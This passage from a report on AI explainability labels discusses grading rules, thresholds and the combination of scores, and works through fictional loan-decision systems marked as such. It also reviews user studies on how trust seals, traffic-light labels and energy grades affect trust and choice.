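Here σ is +1 if a higher value is better, as for accuracy, and −1 if a lower value is better, as for running time. The reference model always has an index of 1. A model that is 20% more accurate than the reference has an index of 1.2, and one that takes 10% longer has an index of 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.9.

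Each index gets a letter from A to E, depending on which of five bands it falls in, and the overall grade is the weighted median of these letters. To find it, the assessor orders the letters from best to worst and adds up their weights until the sum reaches half of the combined weight. The letter reached at that point is the grade. Complexity, predictive quality and resource use count equally. Within resource use, power draw has a weight of 0.6 and running time 0.4. Fischer and colleagues later showed these labels to practitioners.

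The method produced some surprising grades in a trial with ten data sets. On a German data set about credit risk, a linear model with 21 parameters got an A. Its predictive performance was only 2.6% better than the reference model's, but it ran eight times as fast and had less than a four-hundredth of the parameters, so the A seems fair for efficiency. Another linear model, which judged whether two photographs showed the same person, also got an A, although it scored 52.9% for predictive quality and tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. This happened because the grade is a median, so good letters for size and resources outweighed a poor one for predictive quality, which matters most to a user.

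An explainability label could use the same index, with a very simple explanation as the reference, such as always naming missed payments. That explanation gives the right main reason in 58% of B's test cases. B's lower result is 71%, so its index is 71 ÷ 58 = 1.22. If the assessor counted mistakes instead, the index would be 42 ÷ 29 = 1.45, because the simple explanation is wrong in 42% of cases and B in 29%. A ratio also makes little sense for metrics that can be zero or negative, such as many correlations. If the reference scored 0.02 and the product 0.10, the index would be 5 even though the product was nearly useless.

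Relative grades are easy to update, because the assessor only has to choose a new reference. If next year's reference explainer scores 75%, B's index falls to 0.95 although nothing about B has changed. Relative grades help buyers see which product is ahead, and they prevent a whole market from ending up in the top grade. But the best explainer on the market still gets an A even if all of them are poor.

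Sometimes only a relative grade is available. *The Care Label Concept* used one for neural networks because the known theoretical guarantees did not distinguish between types of network. It ranked only four networks, and adding a fifth could have changed the letter grades of the others. An absolute grade is better for explanations because a refused applicant needs to know how often the chart gives the real reason, not how it compares with other lenders' charts.

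### Explainers P and Q

Any scheme that produces a single grade has to combine the scores for different properties. Suppose two explainers, P and Q, have scores from 0 to 4 for faithfulness, stability and comprehensibility. P scores 4, 1 and 4, and Q scores 3 on all three.

| Rule | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | Q |
| Mean with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | 3.25 | 3 | P |
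| Median | 4 | 3 | P |

The measurements are the same in every row. If *w* is the weight for stability, P's weighted mean is 4 − 3*w*, so P wins whenever *w* is less than a third. Whoever sets that weight therefore chooses the winner, and a vendor who knows both products' scores can easily find a respectable argument for a weight that makes its own product win.

A mean allows a strength to make up for a weakness. This is reasonable for separate benefits, such as the price and size of a washing machine, but much less so for explanations, whose properties depend on one another. A chart that is easy to understand but wrong is worse than a confusing one, because more people will believe it. P has a milder version of this problem. It is faithful and clear, but an applicant who asks twice may get two different main reasons and not know which to work on.

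The minimum suits explanations better for that reason. It also avoids the assumption, built into every mean of letters or points, that a step from 1 to 2 counts as much as a step from 3 to 4. However, an explainer that scores 1 on everything ties with P, and a vendor gains nothing by improving any property except the worst. P's weakness may even be easy to fix with an exact calculation. A label should therefore print all three scores, or the lowest one if a shop or regulator insists on a single number.

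### Thresholds and missing results

Before anyone can combine scores, the measurements have to become points. In the absence of agreed thresholds, those below are a proposal for loan decisions. Faithfulness depends on how much better the explainer does than a simple comparison:

improvement = (explainer's result − simple result) ÷ (100% − simple result)

| Points | Faithfulness: improvement | Stability: repeat runs with the same top three inputs | Comprehensibility: applicants who can name the main reason |
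|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Below 50% | Below 25% |
| 1 | Below 25% | 50% to below 75% | 25% to below 50% |
| 2 | 25% to below 50% | 75% to below 90% | 50% to below 75% |
| 3 | 50% to below 75% | 90% to below 99% | 75% to below 90% |
| 4 | 75% or more | 99% or more | 90% or more |

B's faithfulness is 83% in one version of the test and 71% in the other, because the replacement values differ. If the simple comparison scores 58% in both versions, B's improvement is 25 ÷ 42 = 60% in the first and 13 ÷ 42 = 31% in the second. B would get 3 points or 2, depending on a technical choice that applicants won't know about. The label should use the lower result, because otherwise vendors will pick whichever replacement value gives them the higher score.

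Thresholds exaggerate small differences. Products with comprehensibility of 74% and 76% get different scores, although a fresh group of applicants could easily reverse their order. B's 62% comes from only 50 people, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 75%, which spans three scores. With 200 people, the margin would shrink to about 7 points and B's score of 2 would be fairly reliable. A rule could require enough participants for the whole range to fall within one score, or award the score for the bottom of the range.

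Labels also need a rule for missing results, because omitting a poor result can raise a product's grade. If P's vendor doesn't test stability and the label averages only the remaining scores, P's mean rises from 3 to 4, above Q's. VDE's skippable indicators avoid this problem only if assessors skip only questions that don't apply, such as privacy questions for a product that uses no personal data. Printing "not tested" and withholding any overall grade is more accurate than scoring an untested property as 0. A 0 would remove the incentive to skip tests, but it would also suggest that the product had been tested and failed.

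### One scale or two

The VDE scale for explainability puts interpretable models at the top and models that need an added explanation lower down. One argument for this order is that people who agree with Rudin that lenders should use interpretable models would want the grade to steer buyers toward them.

A single scale would nevertheless mix up whether a model is readable with how well applicants can understand its decisions. B might get the same letter with an excellent explainer as with a poor one, because the model is the same, although its applicants would be in very different positions. Even with a readable model, if only 20 of 50 applicants could work out from A's table why the lender had refused them, A would serve those applicants worse than B does, despite its perfect faithfulness.

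The label should therefore give the class of model on one line and the quality of explanations on others. For A, the faithfulness line would read "does not apply". Comprehensibility applies to both systems, and the lender can compare them directly if the vendors ask similar applicants the same question.

### A finished label for System B

With the thresholds above, B gets 2 points for faithfulness, 3 for stability and 2 for comprehensibility. The label shows each score as filled squares out of four, next to the result it is based on. All the figures are fictional.

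| System B, version 2.1 | Estimates whether applicants will repay a personal loan |
|---|---|
| Can a person follow the model itself? | No. It combines 400 decision trees |
| Where do the explanations come from? | A separate program, which compares each applicant with the average past applicant |
| Do they give the real main reason? | ■■□□ In 71–83% of test cases, and 66% for the age group with the lowest result. Always answering "missed payments" would be right in 58% |
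| Do they stay the same? | ■■■□ The same three reasons came top in 91% of repeat runs |
| Do applicants understand them? | ■■□□ 31 of 50 could name the main reason for a refusal |
| Do they show how to get approved? | No |
| Who tested this? | The vendor, in May 2026, on applications from other lenders. No outside check |
| How long is it valid? | Until the vendor changes the model, the explanation program or its settings |

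There is no overall grade. If the lender needed one, the minimum would be 2, and the plain mean (2.33) and weighted mean (2.25) would both round to 2. The choice of rule would matter more if the vendor reported only its better faithfulness result. B's scores would then be 3, 3 and 2, so the plain mean would round up to 3 while the minimum stayed at 2. A stricter label might instead grade faithfulness by the age group with the lowest result. That group's result is 66%, an improvement of only 19% over the simple comparison, so B would lose another square.

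System C also earns two squares, but for passing a different test from System B's. C's stated reasons passed in 64% of cases, compared with 41% for always choosing missed payments, which is an improvement of 39% by the same formula. B's test checks whether the longest bar belongs to the input that moves the estimate most, while C's checks whether fixing a stated problem reverses the decision. C's two squares also don't reflect its failure to mention hidden influences, such as the branch manager's note. C's label would need to word the question about the main reason differently, so that the lender could see that the tests were different.

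## What a simple label leaves out

For System B, the 400 boosted trees with an added explainer, the bar chart reduces the trees to eight bars, and the label then reduces the tests of that chart to a few squares. Each step makes the result easier to read but less exact, and somebody has to decide how much exactness to give up.

### Choosing the length of an explanation

LIME, the method that imitates a model near one case, builds this decision into its formula, L + Ω, where L is the surrogate's error and Ω the penalty for its complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate the error as follows:

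L = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

For each altered case *z*, the method squares the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. The surrogate receives only *z*′, a simplified version that records which parts of the original case remain. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² ÷ σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the real case *x* grows, and σ sets how quickly.

The complexity term can be a fixed penalty for each input in the explanation. B has only eight inputs, but suppose its vendor also sells a model with 30. In this made-up example, an explanation that uses 2 inputs has a fit of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, one that uses 5 has a fit of 0.85, and one that uses 10 has a fit of 0.93. The vendor chooses the explanation with the lowest value of (1 − fit) + penalty × number of inputs.

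| Penalty per input | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 2 inputs |
| 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 5 inputs |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 10 inputs |

The choice changes from 2 inputs to 5 when the penalty drops below 0.05, and from 5 to 10 when it drops below 0.016. A penalty of 0.03 means that an extra input must improve the fit by more than 0.03 to be included. The loan data can't determine the right penalty, because setting it requires a judgement about how much detail readers will tolerate.

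In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used a simpler rule that gave an infinite penalty to any explanation with more than K inputs. They kept K constant but suggested raising it to whatever the user can handle. A vendor that follows this rule with K = 5 gets a fit of 0.85 here, and its label could say "shows 5 of 30 inputs; fit 0.85".

### How much detail people can use

Only tests with people can show how much explanation they can handle. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that a short explanation can lose. Soundness is how truthful each part of the explanation is about the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. A LIME explanation that lists only two inputs is incomplete because it omits the others. It is also unsound to the extent that its weighted sum misrepresents how the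 model uses those two.

Kulesza and colleagues played songs from a music recommender to seventeen people with no background in computer science. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs. Each person received one of four sets of explanations on paper. One set was high in both soundness and completeness, one was medium in both, and the other two were high in one and low in the other. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it. The team then scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10.

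Three of the four highest scores came from people with the fullest and most exact set of explanations. Most people with the medium set scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that set to offer the best balance. Completeness seemed to help more than exactness. More people understood how the system found artists when the explanations were more complete, but fewer did when they were more exact, possibly because the detailed tree diagrams took up their attention. People whose explanations oversimplified the system, reducing its 100 trees to a single question, trusted them least.

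Each group had only four or five people, who were given up to two hours, and few loan applicants would spend that long on a refusal. The study is fair evidence that people can use a full explanation when they have time. For B, it suggests telling the applicant how the chart leads to the decision (the starting estimate of 8%, her 18% and the limit of 12%) before adding any detail about the trees.

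More information can also make an explanation less useful. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people predicted the moves of an AI player in a strategy game. At three decision points, those who saw every type of explanation predicted worst and the control group predicted best. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied.

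Grouping details that have the same effect can also simplify an explanation. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught 99 people rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Some explanations left out details that never affected the answer, and others grouped details, as in "water or mud". People who saw grouped details classified new examples more accurately than people who saw the full rules, although the overall difference between the groups of participants was only just significant (p = 0.049). Leaving details out did not significantly improve accuracy by itself, but people who saw explanations with both changes answered faster. B's vendor could try adding the bars for debt and recent credit applications into one bar called "borrowing".

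Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to B's chart in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, asking 546 people about SHAP charts for a boosted-tree model of house prices. Plain bar charts worked as well as waterfall charts, which place the bars end to end to show that they add up to the prediction, so B's vendor has no strong reason to switch to a more elaborate chart. But participants were much better at answering questions about which inputs mattered most than questions about the direction of an effect or the combined effect of two inputs. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, so B's applicants might find these questions even harder.

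### Reading more than an explanation says

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for medical predictions. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. They judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". With a chart of each input's overall importance, 68% judged the first kind of statement correctly. For the second kind, the highest share of correct answers was 39%, with counterfactuals, and the share was lower with the importance chart. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who noticed what was missing.

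A refused applicant could easily think, wrongly, that B's longest bar shows what she has to fix. Working out what to change is hard even with help. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports an experiment in which 340 participants were worse at changing an input to reverse a model's prediction than at predicting its output. Weights helped more with wine data and rules helped more with mushroom data, so no single form of explanation suits every product.

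*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one counters likely misreadings of the other. For example, B's chart could come with a counterfactual. Until it does, the label should state that the chart does not show how to get approved.

### What a letter hides

Suppose a label grades faithfulness with a single letter and gives an A for any score above 0.80. An explainer scores 0.79, so it gets a B. The score has a standard error of 0.03, which is the typical size of the error due to testing a limited number of cases. If these errors follow a normal distribution, and nobody had reason beforehand to prefer one true score over another, the chance that the explainer really deserves an A is

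1 − Φ((0.80 − 0.79) ÷ 0.03) = 1 − Φ(0.33) ≈ 37%

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If a rival scores 0.81 with the same standard error, it gets an A, yet there is about a 32% chance that the explainer with the B is the better of the two.

Testing more cases reduces the uncertainty slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. If the score is a share of test cases, a standard error of 0.03 corresponds to about 180 cases. With 1,000 cases it would be about 0.013, and the chance of a true score above 0.80 would still be 22%. A stricter rule could award an A only when that chance is at least 90%. An explainer would need a score of about 0.84 with a standard error of 0.03, but only about 0.82 with 1,000 cases, so vendors would benefit from testing more thoroughly.

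The standard error covers only the variation that comes from which cases the vendor happened to test. B's faithfulness fell from 83% to 71% when the vendor changed the replacement value, a difference four times as large as the standard error of 0.03. Testing more cases would not remove that difference. A letter also doesn't show that the vendor tested on other lenders' applicants, or that B and System C, the language model, received their two squares for different tests.

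### Sixteen interviews about AI labels

Fischer and colleagues showed their prototype labels to 16 practitioners, whose comments are this report's most direct evidence of how people read an AI label. Three described themselves as experts, eight as engineers who had trained basic models, four as users of AI services and one as a beginner. The researchers had also invited people with no understanding of AI, but none applied.

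The two models' labels each had a large letter for the overall grade and four coloured icons with figures for accuracy, robustness, running time and power use, but no grade for explainability. The overall grade combined all four measures. The first model got an A and the second a C. The first was faster and used less power, but it classified only 63% of images correctly, compared with 81% for the second.

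The practitioners liked that the labels were quick to use. They made more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions, such as comparing models, and some saw a use for them in presentations to customers. The researchers also showed them a research paper, a model card, a blog article and other reports, which they found slower to use, although several wanted the extra depth.

Some people did not understand what the accuracy and robustness figures on the labels meant. One thought robustness meant that the model rarely hallucinates, which is a problem with language models, not image classifiers. Another asked of the colours, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" The colours showed how a model compared with others, and several people noticed them only when the second label appeared. Others could not tell how much each measure counted towards the overall letter grade.

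The figures were easy to misread because the labels used different units. One label gave power use as 608.827 milliwatt-seconds and the other as 1.64121 watt-seconds, so the model with the smaller number used 2.7 times as much. Six digits also suggest more precision than any buyer needs.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that the labels were too technical for non-experts and not detailed enough for experts. Nobody without AI knowledge took part, so the conclusion about non-experts depends partly on what practitioners expected other people to find difficult. The misreadings are firmer evidence, because a term that confuses people who work with AI will probably confuse loan applicants too. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* lists some of the participants' suggestions, including adding letters to the colours, an explanation on the back and interactive versions for different readers.

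### Food, privacy and energy labels

Older labels, such as those on food, have had more testing. In 2018 Manon Egnell and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 12,000 people in 12 countries ranked foods by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one. Nutri-Score, a single letter from A to E, improved the rankings more than four other formats did, including separate traffic lights for nutrients such as fat, sugar and salt. However, some of the researchers had helped to develop Nutri-Score, and participants were ranking foods by the same quality that the letter summarises. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found insufficient scientific evidence that Nutri-Score is effective.

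A single letter grade works well when everyone wants to rank products on the same property. It is less useful to a food shopper who only wants to avoid salt. Buyers of AI systems often have specific priorities too. One lender may care most about faithfulness, while another may care most about whether applicants understand the chart.

Research on privacy notices suggests that putting the same facts in the same place on every product helps readers more than a short text with the rest behind a link. In 2009, Aleecia McDonald and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared ordinary privacy policies with layered ones, in which a short notice leads to the full text. People answered questions faster with the layered policies, but less accurately. A year later, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues tested the "privacy nutrition label", a standard table, with 764 people. Participants found information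 more quickly and accurately in standard formats than in the usual policies.

The EU's energy label shows how a scale can become less useful as products improve. As appliances became more efficient, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above the original A. Eventually, most new fridges needed at least an A+ to go on the market, so a buyer could mistake one of the worst fridges in the shop for one of the best. In March 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and screens, and set the limits so that almost no products would earn an A at first. A machine could drop from A+++ to B or C without using any more electricity. An explainability label will need the same kind of revision if most explainers one day earn four squares, so it should show the year of its scale. Otherwise, a lender might compare one product's old grade with a rival's new one.

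### Grades, sentences and links

These findings make it possible to compare four layouts for an explainability label.

| Layout | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One grade | Lets buyers rank products in seconds | Hides which property is weak and depends on the choice of weights |
| Several grades | Shows that a product can be strong on one property and weak on another | Readers have to know what each property means |
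| Plain sentences | Can state what a test found and what an explanation does not cover | Slower to compare, and open to flattering wording unless a standard fixes it |
| Short label with a link | Offers detail to those who want it | Many readers may never follow the link |

The last layout is progressive disclosure, an old idea in interface design in which people see the essentials first and open more detail when they want it. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommended it for explaining AI systems, for example by showing a risk score with one short sentence and giving more detail on request.

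The best support for giving details in steps comes from a small experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026). Its 32 participants read about the data behind a tool that recommends property, either in summary or in detail, and either all at once or in steps, then wrote a critique of the tool. Those who got the details in steps wrote the best critiques and reported about as little mental effort as those who read summaries. Details shown all at once did not reliably improve on a summary. The result needs repeating, because only about eight people read each version and the project's page lists no effect sizes. The participants were also asked to evaluate the tool, whereas a busy loan officer has less reason to open a second page.

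Participants in the same experiment preferred the summaries, even though the summaries did not help them evaluate the tool. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) also found a clear preference for shorter explanations of scheduling decisions. A vendor that picks the layout people say they like best will therefore tend to pick the shortest, whether or not it informs them.

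The hard part is deciding what goes on the first page. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users of one system often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. *Better Together?* (2024) sorted explanations into three levels of detail, and some participants said the information most important to them was in the third level. A workable rule for B is to put on the first page anything whose omission could change the lender's choice or mislead an applicant. The link can hold the supporting evidence, such as software settings and results for each age group.

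### A new label for System B

The new label combines several grades with plain sentences and a link. It uses the thresholds proposed earlier, but awards a square only if there is at least a 90% chance that the true result clears the threshold. Under this rule, B loses its third square for stability, which requires a result of 90%. Suppose the vendor's figure of 91% came from 200 repeat runs. The chance that the true figure clears the threshold is then only about 69%. B keeps its two squares for faithfulness and its two for comprehensibility, because the chance is about 96% for each. All the figures are fictional.

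| System B, version 2.1 | Estimates whether applicants will repay a personal loan |
|---|---|
| In short | Nobody can follow this system by reading it. A separate program gives reasons for each decision. They are usually the real ones, but not always |
| Is the main reason the real one? | ■■□□ In 7 to 8 of 10 test cases, and about 2 in 3 for the age group with the lowest result. Always answering "missed payments" would be right in nearly 6 of 10 |
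| Do the reasons stay the same? | ■■□□ In about 9 of 10 repeat runs, the same three reasons came top |
| Do applicants understand them? | ■■□□ About 6 in 10 could name the main reason (50 people tested) |
| What the reasons do not show | What an applicant must change to get approved |
| Who tested this? | Only the vendor, in May 2026, on other lenders' applicants |
| How long is it valid? | Until the vendor changes the model, the explanation program or its settings |
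| How to read the squares | More is better; four is the most. 2026 scale |
| More detail | Link to exact results, test methods and settings |

The sentence at the top is for people who read nothing else. The results are now in round numbers because "7 to 8 of 10" is easier to picture than "71–83%" and a lender doesn't need the extra precision. The label doesn't rely on colour, so it works in black and white and for colour-blind readers.

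B now has two squares in every row. The squares are for comparing products, so this looks uninformative on a single label. If a rival product had four squares for stability and one for faithfulness, the lender would see the difference at once, which an overall grade could hide.

### Testing whether people understand the label

The 31 of 50 applicants who named the main reason for a refusal were reading B's chart, not the label, so the label needs its own test. The vendor could randomly assign participants to see the new label, the earlier version or a single letter. Participants should include loan officers, managers who buy software and recent applicants, with varied education and little knowledge of AI. With about 150 people per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level.

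Some questions should test whether readers understand the label. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), people chose from four descriptions of a percentage in an explanation, only one of which was correct. The same format would suit the two squares for faithfulness. A wrong option might be "The system makes the right decision in half of all cases", since readers could confuse the quality of the explanations with the accuracy of the decisions.

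Other questions should test whether people read claims into the label that it does not make. For example, the vendor could ask, "An applicant who removes the main reason for her refusal will get the loan. True, false, or the label does not say?" The correct answer is "the label does not say." The vendor should also ask how confident people are in their answers, because a reader who is wrong and certain will not follow the link to check.

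A third task is to choose between products. The vendor could show B's label beside one for a rival whose explainer gives the real main reason in 76–80% of cases. If the labels are otherwise the same, "no clear difference" is the right answer. If most people pick a winner anyway, the label makes the figures seem more precise than they are.

People tested on a label should be able to see it while they answer, because questions asked after an explanation has gone also measure memory (*Learning from How Users Interpret*, 2026). Pilot studies for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) found that long texts can turn a test of understanding into a search for information. Many written answers were too short to be useful, and people with expertise could answer from what they already knew. Multiple-choice questions about an invented product avoid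 most of these problems.

The vendor should set the criteria for success before the test starts. If people who see only a letter grade choose between products as well as people who see more detail, and don't draw more false conclusions, the lender would be better off with the letter grade.

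## How labels affect trust and choice

A loan officer could answer every question about System B's label correctly and still believe too many of the reasons in B's bar chart. Researchers have tested several AI labels, and most of them raised trust. But most of the experiments used imaginary products, so they can't show whether the products deserved the extra trust.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as it deserves. Scharowski argues in a dissertation on trust in AI that distrust, like trust, should match the system's actual trustworthiness. An officer with calibrated trust would readily pass on B's reasons if they were nearly always the real ones, and would check them if they often were not.

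A label can raise average trust without improving calibration. Suppose a good explainer gives the real main reason for 80 of 100 refusals and a poor explainer does so for 20, and the officers cannot tell from a chart whether the reason given is right. The table shows what might happen with three kinds of label. A right call means accepting a real reason or rejecting a false one. All the figures are fictional.

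| Label | Reasons accepted from the good explainer | Reasons accepted from the poor explainer | Average | Right calls out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| The same seal on both | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100 |
| An accurate grade | 80% | 20% | 50% | 136 |

With the seal, officers accept far more reasons but make no more correct decisions overall, because they gain 15 with the good explainer and lose 15 with the poor one. The accurate grade doesn't change average acceptance, but it adds 36 correct decisions. Researchers who measured only average trust would conclude that only the seal worked.

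### Seals on imaginary systems

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents, a sample that matched the census by age and gender. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss seal with 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated the same two systems again as if each had earned the seal.

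| Average rating | Without the seal | With the seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The effects were small to medium, ranging from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations. Some of the increase may come from the study's design, because no comparison group gave two ratings without hearing about a seal. Participants who had just read about one could guess which answer the researchers expected. The foundation behind the seal contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample but had no part in the design or analysis.

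Some of the interviewees warned that a seal without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, compared separate groups, which avoided the before-and-after problem. In their first study, 128 people imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional system that screens applications, and some saw a seal for trustworthy AI. On seven-point scales, the seal raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points, trust in its goodwill and integrity by 0.84, and intention to use it by 1.10.

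The second study, with 232 people, added a seal that listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an EU expert group. Compared with no seal, this seal raised trust in competence by 2.63 points, and a plain seal raised it by 2.06. People trusted MyJob more even though the list only named the requirements and didn't show how well MyJob had done on any of them.

The first two studies recruited people through social media and direct messages. The third used a panel of 846 people chosen to resemble the British population and found smaller effects on competence and intention. Average trust in competence was 5.06 with a seal and 4.27 without, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

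The third study also tested whether a seal on one system affects how people judge a competitor without one. After rating the first system, all participants rated a second that had no seal. Those who had just seen a seal rated the second system as less competent than those who hadn't (3.92 compared with 4.21) and were less inclined to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32). Trust in its goodwill and integrity didn't fall significantly.

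These differences are modest, at under a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also told participants that the second system had not received a certification label, whereas a buyer in a real market might never notice that a label was missing. The result still suggests a risk for the lender. If System B had a seal and System A's small vendor had not paid for one, applicants might trust A less, even though A is a scorecard whose points table is the decision rule itself.

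*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered online study, found that seals generally did not affect trust in the AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted someone to verify the system, but they understood verification seals least.

### Traffic lights with nothing behind them

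In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had a red, yellow or green light showing how far they met the EU expert group's seven requirements, and others had no label.

Trust, acceptance and the intention to use a product all rose as the traffic-light label went from red to yellow to green. Participants were also willing to pay more for products rated higher. Advertising slogans made no difference, and the labels did not change opinions of the brands. The evidence that the labels affected trust is overwhelming, with a Bayes factor above 10²³¹, but that figure doesn't measure how large the effect is. Each participant saw all three colours in quick succession, which makes the contrast more obvious than it would be to a buyer looking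 at one product.

People rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. Pfeuffer found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with a label for data security and privacy. If buyers treat an unlabelled product as average, a vendor who expects a red light has a reason to hide the result by leaving the label off.

The products were hypothetical and the levels had no measured basis. Pfeuffer set no thresholds for the lights and paired them with the products at random, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the product. This is a reasonable way to test whether a label has any influence, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A green light would presumably have had the same effect on a bad fridge. The experiment doesn't support Pfeuffer's conclusion that such labels help people calibrate their judgements, because the invented fridges had no true level of trustworthiness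 to compare the ratings with.

### Why the results differ

The issuer is the best-supported explanation for the conflicting results on seals. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) compared several features of a certification and found that the certifying organisation had the most effect on how trustworthy people thought the AI was. The criteria and the frequency of certification had a moderate effect, and self-certification had almost no effect. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in their third study that a specialised foundation had awarded the seal after a check by a panel of experts, which may be why the seal worked. In the Swiss survey, 86% of people wanted a government or a non-governmental organisation to award such labels, and only 5% wanted a company to.

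This explanation has a gap because researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution. People who trusted the issuer in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues may have differed from the others in other ways, such as being more willing to believe official claims of any kind. If the explanation is right, B's current label, which discloses that only the vendor tested the product, would do little to raise trust, and that might be appropriate.

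In Pfeuffer's experiment, people who already trusted AI, or who rated their own knowledge of it highly, reacted more strongly to the labels, rating green products higher and red products lower than other participants did. Pfeuffer treats this as exploratory, partly because people who start near the bottom of a scale can't go much lower. Still, two samples with different attitudes to AI could give different results for the same label.

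The evidence conflicts on whether labels raise trust more when the stakes are high. The Swiss survey found a larger rise in trust for high-stakes uses, and 63% of participants said they would rather have a label for those uses. De Almeida and colleagues found no such difference between systems that screen job or university applicants and systems that recommend music or television series, although participants agreed that the screening systems had more serious consequences. Their result is stronger because they assigned the stakes at random and tested almost three times as many people. The low-stakes ratings in the Swiss survey also started higher, so they had less room to rise.

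The type of label affects which results are possible. A red light lowered trust below the level for an unlabelled product, but a seal can only show that a product passed. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a product without a seal may have failed the audit or never been audited. A lender that wants to avoid systems that explain themselves poorly, as well as feel confident about good ones, should therefore prefer a label with levels.

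### When explanations cause over-reliance

Explanations can lead people to trust a system too much. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), a study of AI that translates computer code, describes two earlier findings. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who saw an automated system make errors began to distrust it, unless someone explained why the errors might happen. With the explanation, people trusted the system and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. Ehrlich and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation when it came with a good reason.

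Both findings fit the later research described above, in which people accepted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, though neither finding concerns bar charts like B's. The second finding is particularly worrying for System C, the language model, which can write a good-sounding reason for any decision.

A label could make this worse. If the officer sees B's four squares for faithfulness and concludes that its refusals are sound, the officer will over-rely on B even more, although the grade describes B's explainer accurately.

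Experience may eventually correct misplaced trust. According to a summary on the website OwnYourAI, research found that trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did, because people had expected more of the certified system. People have little chance to learn this way in lending, because a loan officer rarely finds out whether the reason shown in a chart was the real one, and a refused applicant usually sees only her own case.

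### Do labels change what people choose?

What people say about trust may differ from what they do. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose one of two language models and then use it. Both models had the same invented name, but one had five stars for performance and the other had three. Some participants also saw an energy grade modelled on the EU label, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one.

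The share of people who chose the efficient model rose from 4.7% without the energy grades to 39.3% with them, an odds ratio of 12.89 in the study's statistical model. The grades had a stronger effect on people who cared more about the environment. Most people who saw the grades still chose the model with more stars.

This is much better evidence of influence than a rating of a hypothetical fridge, but participants had nothing to lose by their choice and only two facts to weigh. A lender would also compare price, accuracy and legal risk, so an explainability grade would probably change fewer decisions.

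People in the experiment who had picked the "efficient" option were also less satisfied (a median rating of 5.33, compared with 6.00) and thought its answers were of lower quality (5.00 compared with 5.33), even though both options secretly ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, caused by the expectation of worse performance. Participants chose their own option, so differences between the two groups may also have contributed.

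Officers who saw B's chart with two squares beside it might likewise find it less clear than officers who saw the same chart with four. The vendor should therefore hide the grade when it tests whether applicants understand the chart.

### An experiment that varies quality and label separately

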